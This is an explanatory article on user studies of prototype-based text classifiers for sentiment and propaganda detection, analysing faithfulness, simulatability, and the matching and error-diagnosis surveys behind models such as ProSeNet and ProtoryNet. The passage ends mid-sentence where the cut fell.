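# User studies of prototype explanations for propaganda detection and sentiment classification

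## How a text prototype classifier explains a decision, and what a user study can measure

A text prototype classifier is a neural network that labels a text by comparing it with a small set of learned cases, called prototypes. Given a restaurant review, it might output "negative" and, as its explanation, show one or two older reviews that are close to the new one inside the model. The idea comes from case-based reasoning, which means solving a new problem by recalling similar old ones. In *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019) give the example of a physician who draws on past patients, or a mechanic who remembers cars with the same symptoms. Their network, ProSeNet, took a design that computer-vision researchers had built for images and applied it to text and other sequences.

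An ordinary neural network turns a text into a long list of numbers and the numbers into a label, and nobody can follow the steps by reading the numbers. A prototype classifier bases its label on examples that a lay person can read. Several teams have run studies with students and paid online workers to test whether such explanations help lay people understand the model better. How much their results show depends on how the explanation is computed and on the question the researchers asked.

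### From text to label

ProSeNet has three parts. The first is an encoder, in this case an LSTM (a network that reads a sequence one word at a time and keeps a running memory). It turns the whole text into one vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that works as a position in space. The second part, the prototype layer, holds a set of further vectors of the same length, which training has adjusted. For each prototype the layer computes the straight-line distance d to the text's vector and converts it into a similarity:

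a = exp(−d²)

The similarity is 1 when the two points coincide and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart. It is 0.78 at a distance of 0.5, 0.37 at a distance of 1, and about 0.02 at a distance of 2.

The third part, the linear layer, holds one weight for every pairing of a prototype with a class. The score of a class c is a weighted sum over all k prototypes:

score(c) = w(c,1) × a₁ + w(c,2) × a₂ + … + w(c,k) × aₖ

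Finally, a softmax rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Ming and colleagues don't allow negative weights, so a prototype can only add evidence for a class. They also use training penalties that keep the weights small, push near-duplicate prototypes apart, and pull prototypes and training texts towards each other.

Their own illustration is the review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow", which gets the label negative. The explanation lists two prototypes. One reads "good food but worst service", with a similarity of 0.69 and a weight of 2.1 for negative; the other reads "service is really slow", with a similarity of 0.30 and a weight of 1.1. The sum is

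0.69 × 2.1 + 0.30 × 1.1 = 1.45 + 0.33 ≈ 1.78

About four fifths of the displayed evidence therefore comes from the first prototype. If no other prototype contributed and the positive score were zero, the softmax would give a probability of about 86% for negative. In the actual model, every prototype has some similarity to the review and adds a little to one class or the other, but the explanation lists only the closest. The ProSeNet that Ming and colleagues trained to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative had 80 prototypes with non-negligible weights. A reader who sees only two of them cannot tell how much the others contributed to the score.

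Readers can also be misled if they take the most similar prototype as the main reason for a decision, because each prototype's contribution depends on its weight as well as its similarity. Ming and colleagues show a glowing review next to three prototypes with similarities of 0.86, 0.68 and 0.50 and weights of 1.58, 1.23 and 2.82. Multiplying each similarity by its weight gives contributions of 1.36, 0.84 and 1.41, so the least similar of the three adds the most to the positive score, slightly more than the most similar one.

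Other prototype classifiers do the last step differently, which changes what an explanation can show. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes a model that scores each class by its single closest prototype. The nearest prototype determines the label, so the explanation needs only one example. *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020) introduces ProtoryNet, a model for longer reviews that matches each sentence to one prototype and feeds the sequence of matches into an LSTM. It has no weighted sum to display. The order of the matches carries information: replacing the LSTM with a logistic regression on the prototypes' sentiment scores lowered accuracy on Yelp reviews from 0.962 to 0.825. A reader sees the matches in order but has to guess how the LSTM combined them. *PROTOTEX* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) presents a propaganda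 classifier that keeps the linear layer but feeds it distances instead of similarities.

### How a vector becomes a readable text

People cannot interpret a prototype directly because it is a position in the model's internal space. Designers have two ways to express it in words.

Projection replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest training text, every four passes through the training data in ProSeNet and every ten in ProtoryNet. If projection is the last change to the prototype and the encoder stays fixed afterwards, the model measures distance to the vector of the same text that a person reads. Ming and colleagues also search for a shorter version of the text, dropping words as long as the vector of the remaining text stays close to the prototype. On Yelp, this cut the average prototype from 20.1 words to 15.1 with no significant change in accuracy.

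The alternative is to leave each prototype where training put it and illustrate it with the nearest training text. ProtoTEx does this, and so does an interpretable model in *Learning to Explain* (2025) that approximates a large language model's classifications and shows the closest training sentence for each prototype. These models compare a new text with the prototype, not with the displayed example.

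The effect of showing an example in place of the prototype depends on the distance between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a review lies at distance 0.6 from a prototype, a similarity of 0.70, and that the displayed example lies 0.5 from the same prototype. By the triangle inequality, the review can be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.1 away from the example, so their similarity can be anywhere from 0.99 down to 0.30. A person may therefore correctly judge the example a poor match for the review even when the prototype is a good one.

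Projection closes this gap but leaves a wider one between the vector distance the model measures and the similarity in meaning that people judge. Hase and Bansal describe a favorable review of a bittersweet, humane drama. Its closest prototype was a review praising a first-time director for working around the sappier parts of his screenplay. Their method for highlighting the words behind a match selected no words, and they could not explain why the model ranked this prototype closest.

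### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation like that one may still accurately describe what the model computed. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model", from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Earlier work had often conflated the two. They want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation loses part of the computation by simplifying it.

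An explanation can seem sensible to readers without being faithful to the classifier, as an invented example shows. A classifier has learned, through an accident of its training data, that restaurant reviews which mention parking are negative, and words about food have little effect on its vectors. It labels the review "The soup was cold and we could not find parking" negative. One explanation shows the prototype that produced the score, a line from a one-star review that reads "Plenty of parking behind the building." This explanation is faithful, but to most readers it would look like a malfunction. A second explanation comes from a separate program that searches the training data for similar complaints. It shows "My soup arrived cold and nobody apologised," which readers would find sensible even though it had no part in the score. Most readers would prefer the second explanation and wrongly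 conclude that the classifier responds to cold soup.

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, uses their definition of faithfulness. It treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and the indirect tests researchers use instead give results that vary across tasks and models.

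Prototype classifiers have a stronger claim to faithful explanations than most classifiers, because the similarities and weights they show are part of the actual computation. Das and colleagues call these explanations faithful by design for this reason. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier advised readers to treat such claims as unproven until someone tests them.

### Five things to ask of participants

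User studies mostly measure something other than faithfulness. The most closely related measure is simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's outputs. Hase and Bansal test it in two ways. In forward simulation, a participant predicts the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input, the model's output and the explanation, then predicts the output for an edited version of the input. With the pizza review, the edit might be "pizza is good but service is a little slow". A participant who has seen the two prototypes about bad service has some reason to expect the model to predict negative again. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also distinguishes forward from counterfactual simulation, for explanations that large language models write about themselves.

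Researchers differ on how simulatability relates to faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) says simulatability can be viewed as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model, and then uses it as a measure of usefulness. Jacovi and Goldberg list forward simulation among the existing approaches to faithfulness, because an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different outputs from the model's own. This test is better at detecting unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones, because a person can predict correctly while ignoring the explanation. For example, ProSeNet's accuracy on short Yelp reviews is 95.5%, so a reader who always recognised the true label would predict the model's output 95.5% of the time without seeing any prototypes. The subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*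 (2026) warns that language models standing in for human participants also "can bypass explanations".

Prediction is one of five tasks that researchers have set in studies of prototype explanations.

| Task | What participants do | What it measures directly | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match (Ming and colleagues; Hong and colleagues) | Choose, from a few displayed examples, the one closest to a given text | Agreement between people's sense of similarity and the model's | Whether the chosen prototype had much influence on the label |
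| Diagnose (Hong and colleagues) | Look at a wrong prediction and name the prototype that caused it | Whether people can spot a bad match | Whether the error would go away if that match changed |
| Predict (Hase and Bansal; Das and colleagues) | Say what the model will output, for the same text or an edited one | Simulatability | Whether people used the explanation or simply judged the text |
| Judge the text (Das and colleagues) | Decide for themselves what the right label is, with the explanation at hand | Whether the examples, and any prediction shown with them, improve people's own accuracy | Whether the examples had anything to do with the model's label |
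| Rate (Hong and colleagues; Hase and Bansal) | Score the explanation or the difficulty of using it | Opinion, which is close to plausibility | Whether people with a high opinion understand the model better |

Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate explanations with the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" Participants cannot look inside the system to check, so their ratings measure whether the explanation seems to show the reason, even though the question is worded as one about faithfulness. The diagnosis test has a similar weakness in its answer key. Hong and colleagues determined which prototype was at fault by discussing it among themselves, and they report that participants mostly came to agree with them, so the result measures agreement between two groups of readers.

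Sample sizes also need careful interpretation, because a response is one answer to one item and a participant usually gives many. Hase and Bansal report 2,166 responses from 39 test sessions with about 30 students. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, as do answers to the same item, so 2,166 responses carry far less information than 2,166 separate people would provide. Hase and Bansal accounted for this by resampling both people and items when they estimated their margins of error.

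### Reviews and propaganda

Most of the studies use one of two kinds of text. The first is short reviews, from Yelp or film-review collections, labeled positive or negative. Ming and colleagues kept Yelp reviews of fewer than 25 words, partly so that participants could read and compare them easily, and counted three stars or more as positive. Hase and Bansal used 10,662 film-review excerpts. Most adults can tell a positive review from a negative one, so participants can already do the classifier's task.

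Propaganda detection requires a skill that most people lack. The standard corpus comes from *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019). It contains 451 news articles with 21,230 sentences, annotated for 18 propaganda techniques, including loaded language, name-calling, appeals to fear, straw-man arguments and whataboutism (answering a criticism with a charge of hypocrisy). In the sentence-level task, a classifier predicts whether a sentence contains at least one of these techniques. The cue can be very small. In one of the corpus's examples of loaded language, a phrase about a lawmaker's "childish shouting", the effect comes mostly from one adjective.

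Da San Martino and colleagues decided against crowdsourcing the annotation because learning 18 techniques takes too long for casual workers and, in early trials, the average annotator rarely recognised propaganda that matched their own beliefs. They hired professionals instead, who also struggled. Two pairs of annotators worked independently, and their agreement on which passages to mark was 0.30 for one pair and 0.34 for the other, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was low mainly because one annotator would miss a passage that the other had caught. Each pair then reviewed every case with a third person to settle the final version, and the whole corpus took 395 hours.

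In Da San Martino and colleagues' results, a trivial classifier that labels every test sentence propaganda is right 23.9% of the time, so about 24% of the test sentences in this corpus contain propaganda. Das and colleagues write that 35.2% of the corpus's sentences do, which seems too high and affects how hard the task looks. Da San Martino and colleagues give 35.2% as the number of marked instances (7,485) divided by the number of sentences, and one sentence can hold several instances.

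The choice of text determines which of the five tasks are informative. Explanations can hardly improve people's judgement of a review they already understand, and because people read reviews easily, it is hard to tell whether prototypes helped them predict a sentiment classifier correctly. Explanations have room to help with propaganda, and the workers whom Da San Martino and colleagues ruled out as annotators are the sort of readers who would need that help. But a reader who cannot recognise propaganda in a sentence may not recognise it in the displayed example either, and so has little basis for saying whether the two belong together.

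## Asking people which prototype matches a review

Most people can understand a restaurant review without help, so researchers can ask lay people whether a review matches a prototype and expect usable answers. The matching test is a multiple-choice version of this question, and studies of both ProSeNet and ProtoryNet used it on Yelp reviews.

### ProSeNet's test

Ming and colleagues did not ask people directly whether an explanation was interpretable, because the answer is subjective. They recruited workers without machine-learning expertise on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each question showed a target review and asked workers to choose the sentence with "the most similar sentimental semantics". One option was the prototype that the model rated most similar to the review. Two others were random picks from the model's other prototypes, and the last was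 "None of the above".

The sample question is harder than it sounds because the target review and all three prototypes are very positive. A worker has to decide which prototype's enthusiasm is closest to the target's. The target praises a restaurant's food and service and recommends the mushrooms with the steak. One prototype mentions entertainment and sangria, another a delightful owner, and the third chocolate raspberry and pistachio flavors in Toronto.

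The workers also saw slightly more text than the model used. ProSeNet shortens its prototypes by dropping words, but the questions showed the full sentence with the remaining words in capitals. In the last clause of the sangria prototype, the model kept "TRY" but dropped "sangria is a must". A worker might choose that option because "must try" resembles the target's advice to try the mushrooms, even though "must" had no effect on the model's vector.

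Ming and colleagues took 70 target reviews from their validation set, which was kept apart from training. They grouped the reviews by closest prototype and sampled across the groups to cover a wide range of prototypes. They split the questions into four questionnaires of 17 or 18 and added three quality checks to each, such as a repeated question with the options reordered or a question with an obvious answer. They collected 20 responses per questionnaire.

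They then removed anyone who failed more than one quality check. Next, they treated the most popular option on each question as the correct answer and removed everyone who had picked the correct answer less than half the time. This left an average of 12.5 valid answers out of 20 per question. After the first round, they edited some of the prototypes and ran a second round.

| | Round one | Round two, after the edits |
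|---|---|---|
| Questions where the model's top prototype was the majority's choice | 61.8% | 68.2% |
| Average worker's agreement with the majority | 66.7% | 69.8% |
| "None of the above" | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Valid answers per question | 12.5 | 12.3 |

In the first round, the model's top prototype won 61.8% of the questions. It would have won about a third if workers had found it no closer to the review than two random prototypes, and with around 60 scored questions, a result this high would almost never happen by chance. ProSeNet's similarity measure therefore partly agrees with people's judgments. How much they agree, and on what, depends on the scoring and on the choice of wrong answers.

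### What majority voting does to the scores

Ming and colleagues measured the workers' accuracy against an answer key made from the same workers' votes. This inflates the workers' score, because each worker's vote helps decide which answer counts as correct. For example, if twelve people guess at random among four options, each has a 25% chance of picking any option fixed in advance. But the most popular option gets 4.9 of the twelve votes on average, so the group would score 41% against its own most popular answer. The effect is smaller when people mostly agree, and only the raw votes would show how large it was here. The model's score is not inflated in this way, because its choices don't count toward the answer key.

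The second filter raises the workers' score further. It removes people for disagreeing with the majority, and the score then measures how often the remaining people agree with the majority. Some of those removed were surely careless, since paid online surveys attract people who click through without reading, but others may have read every sentence and judged similarity differently.

Suppose individual agreement averaged 60% before filtering, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Removing everyone below 50% would cut about a quarter of the workers and leave the rest with an average of 66% and a standard deviation of 11 points. Ming and colleagues report 66.7% and 11.3, which fits an unfiltered average of 60% but doesn't prove it. If that was the average, the model's 61.8% already equaled the average worker's agreement.

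For this reason, the workers' score is a poor benchmark for the model. Ming and colleagues conclude from the first round that "there is still a gap" between the model's explanations and the human standard, and from the second that the model is only 1.6 points behind. Both gaps depend on a threshold that they chose. The workers' score is also not an upper limit, since a model that always picked the crowd's favorite would score 100% and beat nearly every individual.

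Ming and colleagues also left out the questions on which most workers chose "None of the above", which favors the model. Those workers rejected the model's best match, so the explanation failed by the test's own standard. If the 13.1% in their results is the share of such questions, as it appears to be, counting them as misses lowers the model's score from 61.8% to 53.7% in round one and from 68.2% to 59.3% in round two.

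The other choice is to count questions instead of answers, so a question on which 5 of 12 workers picked the model's prototype and the rest split their votes counts as much as one on which all 12 picked it. On a typical question, about two thirds of workers agreed with the majority. If that share was the same whether or not the majority picked the model's prototype, then at least 41% of individual answers matched the model (0.618 × 0.667). The figure could be as high as 54% if every minority vote on the other questions went to the model's prototype (adding 0.382 × 0.333). So a person who sees ProSeNet's best match next to two random prototypes picks it roughly half the time.

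### Matching on sentiment alone

The random alternatives make it hard to tell what the workers and the model agreed about. ProSeNet rarely gets the sentiment of a short Yelp review wrong, so a positive review nearly always lies closest to a positive prototype. A randomly drawn alternative has a good chance of being negative, and a worker can then reject it on sentiment alone.

It is possible to work out how well a model would score if its prototypes matched reviews on sentiment and nothing more. Assume that half of the prototypes are positive and that workers choose at random among the options with the right sentiment. For a positive review there are three cases:

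- Both random options are negative in a quarter of the questions. The model's prototype wins every time, which contributes 25 points.
- Exactly one is negative in half of the questions. The model's prototype wins half the time, which contributes another 25 points.
- Both are positive in the last quarter. The model's prototype wins a third of the time, which contributes 8.3 points.

The total is 58.3% for both positive and negative reviews. Ming and colleagues do not report how many prototypes belonged to each class, but a two-to-one split would still give about 56%. They measured 61.8%, with a margin of error of around 12 points. The test is therefore too small to tell whether the prototypes match reviews only on sentiment or do considerably better.

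The question asked about sentiment, so workers who went by sentiment were following instructions. But a prototype that shares only the review's sentiment gives a reader no more information than the label "positive" does. The explanation is useful if it shows which sort of positive review the model matched this one to, such as a short burst of compliments or a "good food, but" complaint. Drawing the wrong options from the same class as the correct prototype would have tested this directly. The score for a model that captures only sentiment would then fall to a third, and any higher score would reflect more than sentiment.

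### Editing the prototypes

Ming and colleagues also wanted to know whether people could improve the model by correcting its prototypes, and they used the first round to find prototypes to correct. For each question on which the model and the majority disagreed, they looked at the prototype the model had proposed and the validation reviews closest to it. If they judged those reviews to be a mixture of positive and negative, they deleted the prototype. If the reviews agreed in sentiment but the prototype represented them badly, perhaps because part of the sentence was misleading, they replaced it with one of the reviews. They replaced 13 prototypes and deleted 5.

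They then continued training the model with the edited prototypes held in place. At each step the model recomputed every prototype's vector from its text, and the encoder adjusted around those texts. This keeps the explanations of the edited ProSeNet faithful, because each prototype's vector still comes from the text shown to the reader. Printing a more readable sentence next to an unchanged vector could raise a matching score with far less effort, but the explanation would then describe a comparison the model never made. Test accuracy rose by 0.1 points, so the more readable prototypes did not reduce accuracy.

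The claim about people is weaker. Ming and colleagues write that the model's score "increased significantly" from 61.8% to 68.2%, but they report no statistical test. They do not state how many questions they scored, but if nine of the 70 went to "None of the above", 61 remained in each round. A standard test for the difference between two proportions then gives p ≈ 0.46, meaning that if the edits had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur almost half the time. The exact count makes little difference, since 34 out of 55 and 45 out of 66, which reproduce the two percentages exactly, give the same p-value. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 23. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of this size, the researchers would have needed about 870 scored questions per round.

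That calculation assumes that round two used new questions. Ming and colleagues say only that they used "the same procedure", so the second group of workers may have seen the original 70. If they did, the score on new reviews could be lower than the second-round score, because the researchers had chosen which prototypes to edit by looking at the questions the model got wrong.

Reusing the same questions would allow a more sensitive test, since each question could be compared with itself, but the rise still would not be statistically significant. On 61 questions, 6.4 points is a net gain of about four. In the best case, four questions moved into agreement and none moved out, and an exact test gives p = 0.125. With no moves in the other direction, at least six would be needed to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. The gain would also be small for the effort involved, since the model had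 missed about 23 of the 61 questions and the researchers had changed 18 of the prototypes behind those misses.

The edits may still have been useful. Deleting a prototype whose neighbors disagree about sentiment is sensible, and the accuracy result shows that it did no harm. Agreement among workers also rose by 3.1 points in round two, perhaps because the edited prototypes were easier to tell apart, or just because a different group of workers answered.

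### ProtoryNet's survey

ProtoryNet matches single sentences, whereas ProSeNet matches whole reviews. The first version of the ProtoryNet paper, *Interpretable Sequence Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020), reported a survey of 58 people, 35 of them non-technical. The journal version, *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectories* (Hong, Wang and Baek, 2023), reported 111 people, including 42 from Mechanical Turk who described themselves as non-technical. The other 69 came from the researchers' own institution, held at least a master's degree and had advanced knowledge of recurrent neural networks, the family of models that includes LSTMs. The journal version doesn't mention the smaller survey, so it's unclear whether the 111 include the earlier 58. If the researchers added people after seeing the first results, their p-values would be somewhat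 too low.

Hong and colleagues' survey copied the format of ProSeNet's, including the wording of the instruction. Participants chose among the model's prototype, two random ones and "None of the above". Ten questions covered ProtoryNet and ten a ProSeNet that Hong and colleagues had trained themselves. The survey then asked how easy the choice had been and had participants diagnose wrong predictions.

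Hong and colleagues scored the answers more simply, by how often participants chose the model's own prototype, which avoids the circular answer key. Agreement was higher for ProtoryNet than for ProSeNet in both groups, and the difference was significant each time in t-tests (a standard comparison of two averages). The rates appear only in a bar chart. The only indication of their size in the text is that the average in a later test, about 60%, was lower than people's accuracy in selecting single prototypes.

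Their published sample question has the same weakness as ProSeNet's random options, but worse. The target is "It was delicious". The options are "They are great", a sentence about not signing up for any of the plans and never returning, and "Great location but low on amenities". Only the first is plainly positive, so anyone who can tell praise from complaint will choose it, even though it doesn't mention food. If many of the ten questions were like this, a high score shows that the encoder separates praise from complaint, which the classifier has to do anyway.

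Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between technical and non-technical participants, and they conclude that lay people understand prototypes equally well. The survey does not fully support that conclusion because it could not reliably detect small differences. Someone who answers ten questions with a 70% chance of agreement on each will vary by about 14 points from one set of questions to another. With groups of 69 and 42, the survey would probably not have detected a true difference smaller than about 8 points. The result does rule out a large disadvantage for lay readers, which is useful because these explanations are meant for them.

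Ten questions per model is also a small number of reviews. The t-tests account for chance variation between people but not between reviews, so they don't show whether the results would hold for other reviews. Suppose agreement varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible when some matches are obvious and others are odd. The average over ten questions then has a standard error of about 9 points, and the difference between two models has a standard error of about 13, however many people take the survey. A gap between ProtoryNet and ProSeNet would have to be large before anyone could expect it to hold on new reviews.

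### Sentences against whole reviews

Ming and colleagues had trained ProSeNet only on Yelp reviews of fewer than 25 words. Hong and colleagues trained it on Yelp reviews of all lengths, only about 9% of which were that short, so many of its prototypes were long. One prototype in their survey materials is a supermarket review that covers opening hours, customer service, well-stocked shelves and the price of deli food. A participant comparing a long review with a prototype like that has to consider several topics in each. With ProtoryNet, a participant may only have to compare two short sentences, such as "It was delicious" and "They are great".

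The two models therefore differ in text length as well as method, and they also differ in encoder. ProtoryNet used a sentence encoder pretrained by other researchers on large amounts of general text, which would place "delicious" near "yummy" before any training on Yelp reviews. The ProSeNet in the survey used an LSTM encoder with no comparable pretraining described. ProtoryNet's better agreement with people could come from matching sentence by sentence, from shorter texts or from the better encoder, and the survey has no condition that separates these. Giving both models single sentences or the same encoder would have helped separate them.

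Judging by the models' accuracy, review length seems to matter a good deal. Hong and colleagues compared ProSeNet with a version of ProtoryNet whose sentence encoder they had left unchanged. On Yelp reviews under 25 words, ProSeNet was right 94.3% of the time and ProtoryNet 86.3%. On longer reviews, ProtoryNet did better, with 94.9% to ProSeNet's 93.1%. No one has asked people to compare the two models' matches on short texts, the kind ProSeNet was designed for.

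The survey supports the claim that, for reviews of ordinary length, people find it easier to agree with a match between two sentences than with a match between two whole reviews. Hong and colleagues explain that a long review discusses several things in a mixture of tones, so a reader has trouble finding another one like it. This is a reason to prefer sentence-level prototypes when designing explanations for long texts. The survey is much weaker evidence that ProtoryNet's measure of similarity is closer to human judgment than ProSeNet's.

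### Matching a whole sequence

A single matched sentence explains only part of a ProtoryNet prediction, because the model classifies a review from the whole sequence of matches. Hong and colleagues therefore ran a second survey in which participants read a review and chose, from four options, the sequence of prototypes that the model had assigned to it. The researchers assembled the three wrong sequences from the same set of prototypes. Excluding people who left questions unanswered or spent less than a minute on the four questions left 37 participants. On average, about 60% of the answers were correct, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

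The four reviews were the ones the paper uses to illustrate how ProtoryNet works. Authors tend to pick clear examples, so a random sample of reviews might well have given a lower figure. Also, if the wrong sequences differed from the right one at several points, a participant who was sure of a single sentence could have ruled them out without understanding the sequence.

The survey also compared a model with 15 prototypes to one with 100. Hong and colleagues expected that with fewer prototypes, each sentence would lie further from its closest match, making the resemblance less obvious, but the prototypes would be easier to tell apart. They randomly assigned about 18 participants to each model, and each participant answered four questions. A comparison this small would reliably detect only a difference of more than 20 points, and they draw no conclusion in their discussion about which number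 of prototypes works better.

For one of the four reviews, agreeing with the model meant accepting a match between a positive sentence and a negative one. The review starts and ends with praise, and its third sentence reads "Yes, it's pricey but well worth it." The 15-prototype model matches this sentence to a complaint from a customer who would rather pay such prices at a place with good service. That prototype has a sentiment score of 0.028, where 0 is fully negative. Both sentences are about price, but they disagree about whether the place is worth it. Participants who matched by sentiment, as the first survey had instructed, would have reason to reject the pair. They could still find the right sequence from the other three sentences, two of which the model matches to "I love this place".

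Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder sometimes places sentences with different meanings close together. They also acknowledge that the similarity score comes with no explanation, so users "may still not understand why one sentence is similar to another." They hope that newer language models will improve the encoder and explain the scores. An explanation written by a second model would be easier to read, but someone would have to check that it described the distance the first model had computed.

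## Asking people to find the prototype behind an error

In their survey of 111 people, Hong and colleagues tested whether participants could work out why ProtoryNet or ProSeNet had mislabeled a review. A person can agree with a model about which texts are alike and still be unable to do this.

### The lessons and the questions

Each participant was randomly assigned to one of the two models, given a short lesson on how that model makes predictions, and asked three questions, each about a different wrong prediction. In the published samples, a question shows the review, its true sentiment, the model's prediction and three prototypes from the explanation. The participant had to say which prototype caused the error or choose "I can't decide". Someone who picked a prototype at random would be right a third of the time.

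Participants assigned to ProtoryNet learned that every prototype has a sentiment score between 0 (negative) and 1 (positive), and that the model bases its decision on how the scores change over the review. Their example was a four-sentence review that started by praising the food and ended with a promise not to return. Its prototypes scored 0.9, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1. The lesson pointed out the drop but gave no rule for turning a sequence of scores into a label.

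Participants assigned to ProSeNet did get a rule, taught with the glowing review and its three prototypes from Ming and colleagues' paper. They learned to add up the three prototypes' contributions (similarity times weight) and to call the review positive because the total, 3.61, is above zero. All three prototypes were positive, so participants had to work out for themselves that a negative prototype's contribution is subtracted.

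Both technical and non-technical participants diagnosed ProtoryNet's errors more accurately than ProSeNet's, but the difference was significant only for technical participants. The two groups did about equally well with ProSeNet. The accuracies appear only in a bar chart.

We can conclude little about lay readers from the non-significant result, because only about 21 non-technical participants worked with each model, each answering three questions. If they were right about 60% of the time, the survey could reliably detect only a gap of about 25 percentage points between the models. For the technical participants, with about 35 per model, the smallest reliably detectable gap is about 19 points. The same true advantage could therefore easily be significant in one group and not in the other. It is also possible that technical participants really did benefit more, since they already knew how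 recurrent networks work, which the lesson did not cover.

Each model's score is based on three questions, so a single faulty one could change the result. Hong and colleagues published one question for each model, both about the same review, which the two models labeled positive. The reviewer begins "Don't go", complains that their car had more problems after an $800 bill, and ends with "Unbelievable!"

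### ProSeNet's question

The table applies the lesson's rule to the three prototypes in the ProSeNet question, counting evidence for positive as a plus and evidence for negative as a minus.

| Prototype | Similarity | Label and weight | Contribution as printed | Contribution if prototype 3 is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A supermarket with great service and well-stocked shelves | 0.732 | Positive, 0.784 | +0.574 | +0.574 |
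| 2. A tiny Starbucks with friendly, fast baristas | 0.718 | Negative, 0.445 | −0.320 | −0.320 |
| 3. Fried chicken that exceeded the writer's expectations | 0.715 | Negative, 0.751 | −0.537 | +0.537 |
| Total | | | −0.283 | +0.791 |

The printed total is negative. Participants should conclude from the rule they had just learned that the model labeled the review correctly, but they read in the question that it predicted positive.

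One possible reason is that the question leaves out other prototypes that affected the prediction. The three similarities are almost equal, so there may well be others that are only slightly lower. A single positive prototype with a similarity of 0.71 and a weight of 0.40, which is lower than any weight in the table, would bring the total above zero. The question also gives only one weight per prototype, although ProSeNet's linear layer has one for each class, so a prototype labeled negative may also add some evidence for positive.

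Another possibility is that prototype 3 is mislabeled. It is an enthusiastic review whose writer plans to come back, but its printed label is negative. If the label should have been positive, the total becomes +0.79, which agrees with the model's prediction. This would explain both oddities, but the published materials aren't enough to confirm it or rule it out.

The right answer depends on which explanation is correct. As printed, prototype 1 is the only one that pushes the review towards positive, so it is the natural choice. If prototype 3 is really positive, no single prototype caused the error. Removing prototype 1 would leave a total of +0.22 and removing prototype 3 would leave +0.25, so the review would still come out positive. If hidden prototypes made the difference, participants had no way to find them.

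Reading the texts doesn't help much either. Hong and colleagues describe the task as pointing out an inappropriately matched prototype, but a supermarket, a coffee shop and a plate of fried chicken are all poor matches for a complaint about a car. ProSeNet's participants also had to read 111 words across the three prototypes, compared with 26 for the three in the ProtoryNet question, and the numbers they were supposed to use contradicted the prediction.

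### ProtoryNet's question

For the same review, ProtoryNet matches "Don't go" to a prototype about not returning (score 0.005), the sentence about the car to one about a business swamped by complaint letters (0.198), and "Unbelievable!" to the prototype "but eh" (0.683).

The scores average 0.30, which looks clearly negative, but the model predicted positive. The review in the lesson averages 0.31, and any reader would call it negative. So a participant who averaged the scores would find no error to explain. A participant who looked at the direction of change would see the scores rise, and might reason that if a fall means negative, a rise means positive. That reading fits the prediction and suggests that "but eh" caused the error.

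The answer is reasonable, but a participant could reach it without reading the review. "But eh" is the only prototype with a score above 0.5, so anyone who looks for the score that agrees with the wrong prediction will pick it. The same shortcut works on the ProSeNet question as printed, where prototype 1 is the only one labeled positive. The results therefore don't show whether participants noticed a bad match between two texts or just picked the prototype whose score or label differed from the others. Hiding the scores from half of the participants would have distinguished these two possibilities.

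### The scores are not the model's rule

Hong and colleagues' experiments show that averaging the scores is a poor description of how ProtoryNet decides. Besides replacing the LSTM with logistic regression, they tested a simple average of the matched prototypes' scores, compared with a threshold. This labelled 80.2% of Yelp reviews correctly, against 96.2% for the full model. A decision tree, which can treat scores at different positions in the review differently, reached 92.3%. On film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, averaging was right 50.1% of the time, no better than chance, while the full model reached 88.1%.

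These figures also limit how often the average can agree with the model. With only two labels, the two methods disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so on Yelp they must disagree on at least 16% of reviews and at most about 24%. Someone who reads the explanation by averaging would be wrong about the model's output on roughly one review in five, while the full model mislabels only about one in 26.

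A more basic mismatch than the averaging is that the LSTM never receives the sentiment scores. Hong and colleagues calculate them after training, by feeding each prototype into the model as if it were a complete one-sentence review. For each sentence, the LSTM receives only which prototype was closest and how similar it was. The diagnosis question shows the sentiment score but leaves out the similarity, so a participant can't tell whether "but eh" is close to "Unbelievable!" or is only the closest of several poor matches.

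A model can make an error even when its prototype matches are sensible. Hong and colleagues give the example of a review that calls a shrimp boil very under-seasoned and then praises the service and atmosphere. ProtoryNet sensibly matches the first sentence to a complaint about overcooked burgers and soggy fries, and the second to "I love this place", with scores of 0.019 and 0.972. But the model predicts positive, and the true label is negative. The error comes from how the LSTM weighs a complaint followed by praise, and many people would hesitate over this review too. If the survey had included it, participants asked which prototype caused the error would have had no good answer.

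They traced this error with a separate program that summarises the LSTM as a set of patterns, such as a complaint about food followed by "I love this place". For positive predictions on Yelp, these patterns reproduced the model's behavior on 91.4% of reviews. They are useful as an overview, but they don't match the model on the other 8.6%, which is more than twice the model's own error rate of 3.8%. When the model gets a particular review wrong, the patterns may not match its prediction.

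### How to build a better answer key

Hong and colleagues created their answer key through their own discussion, and it records only which prototype looked out of place to readers. To find out whether that prototype caused the error, they would have had to change the match and run the model again.

For ProtoryNet, the procedure could go like this:

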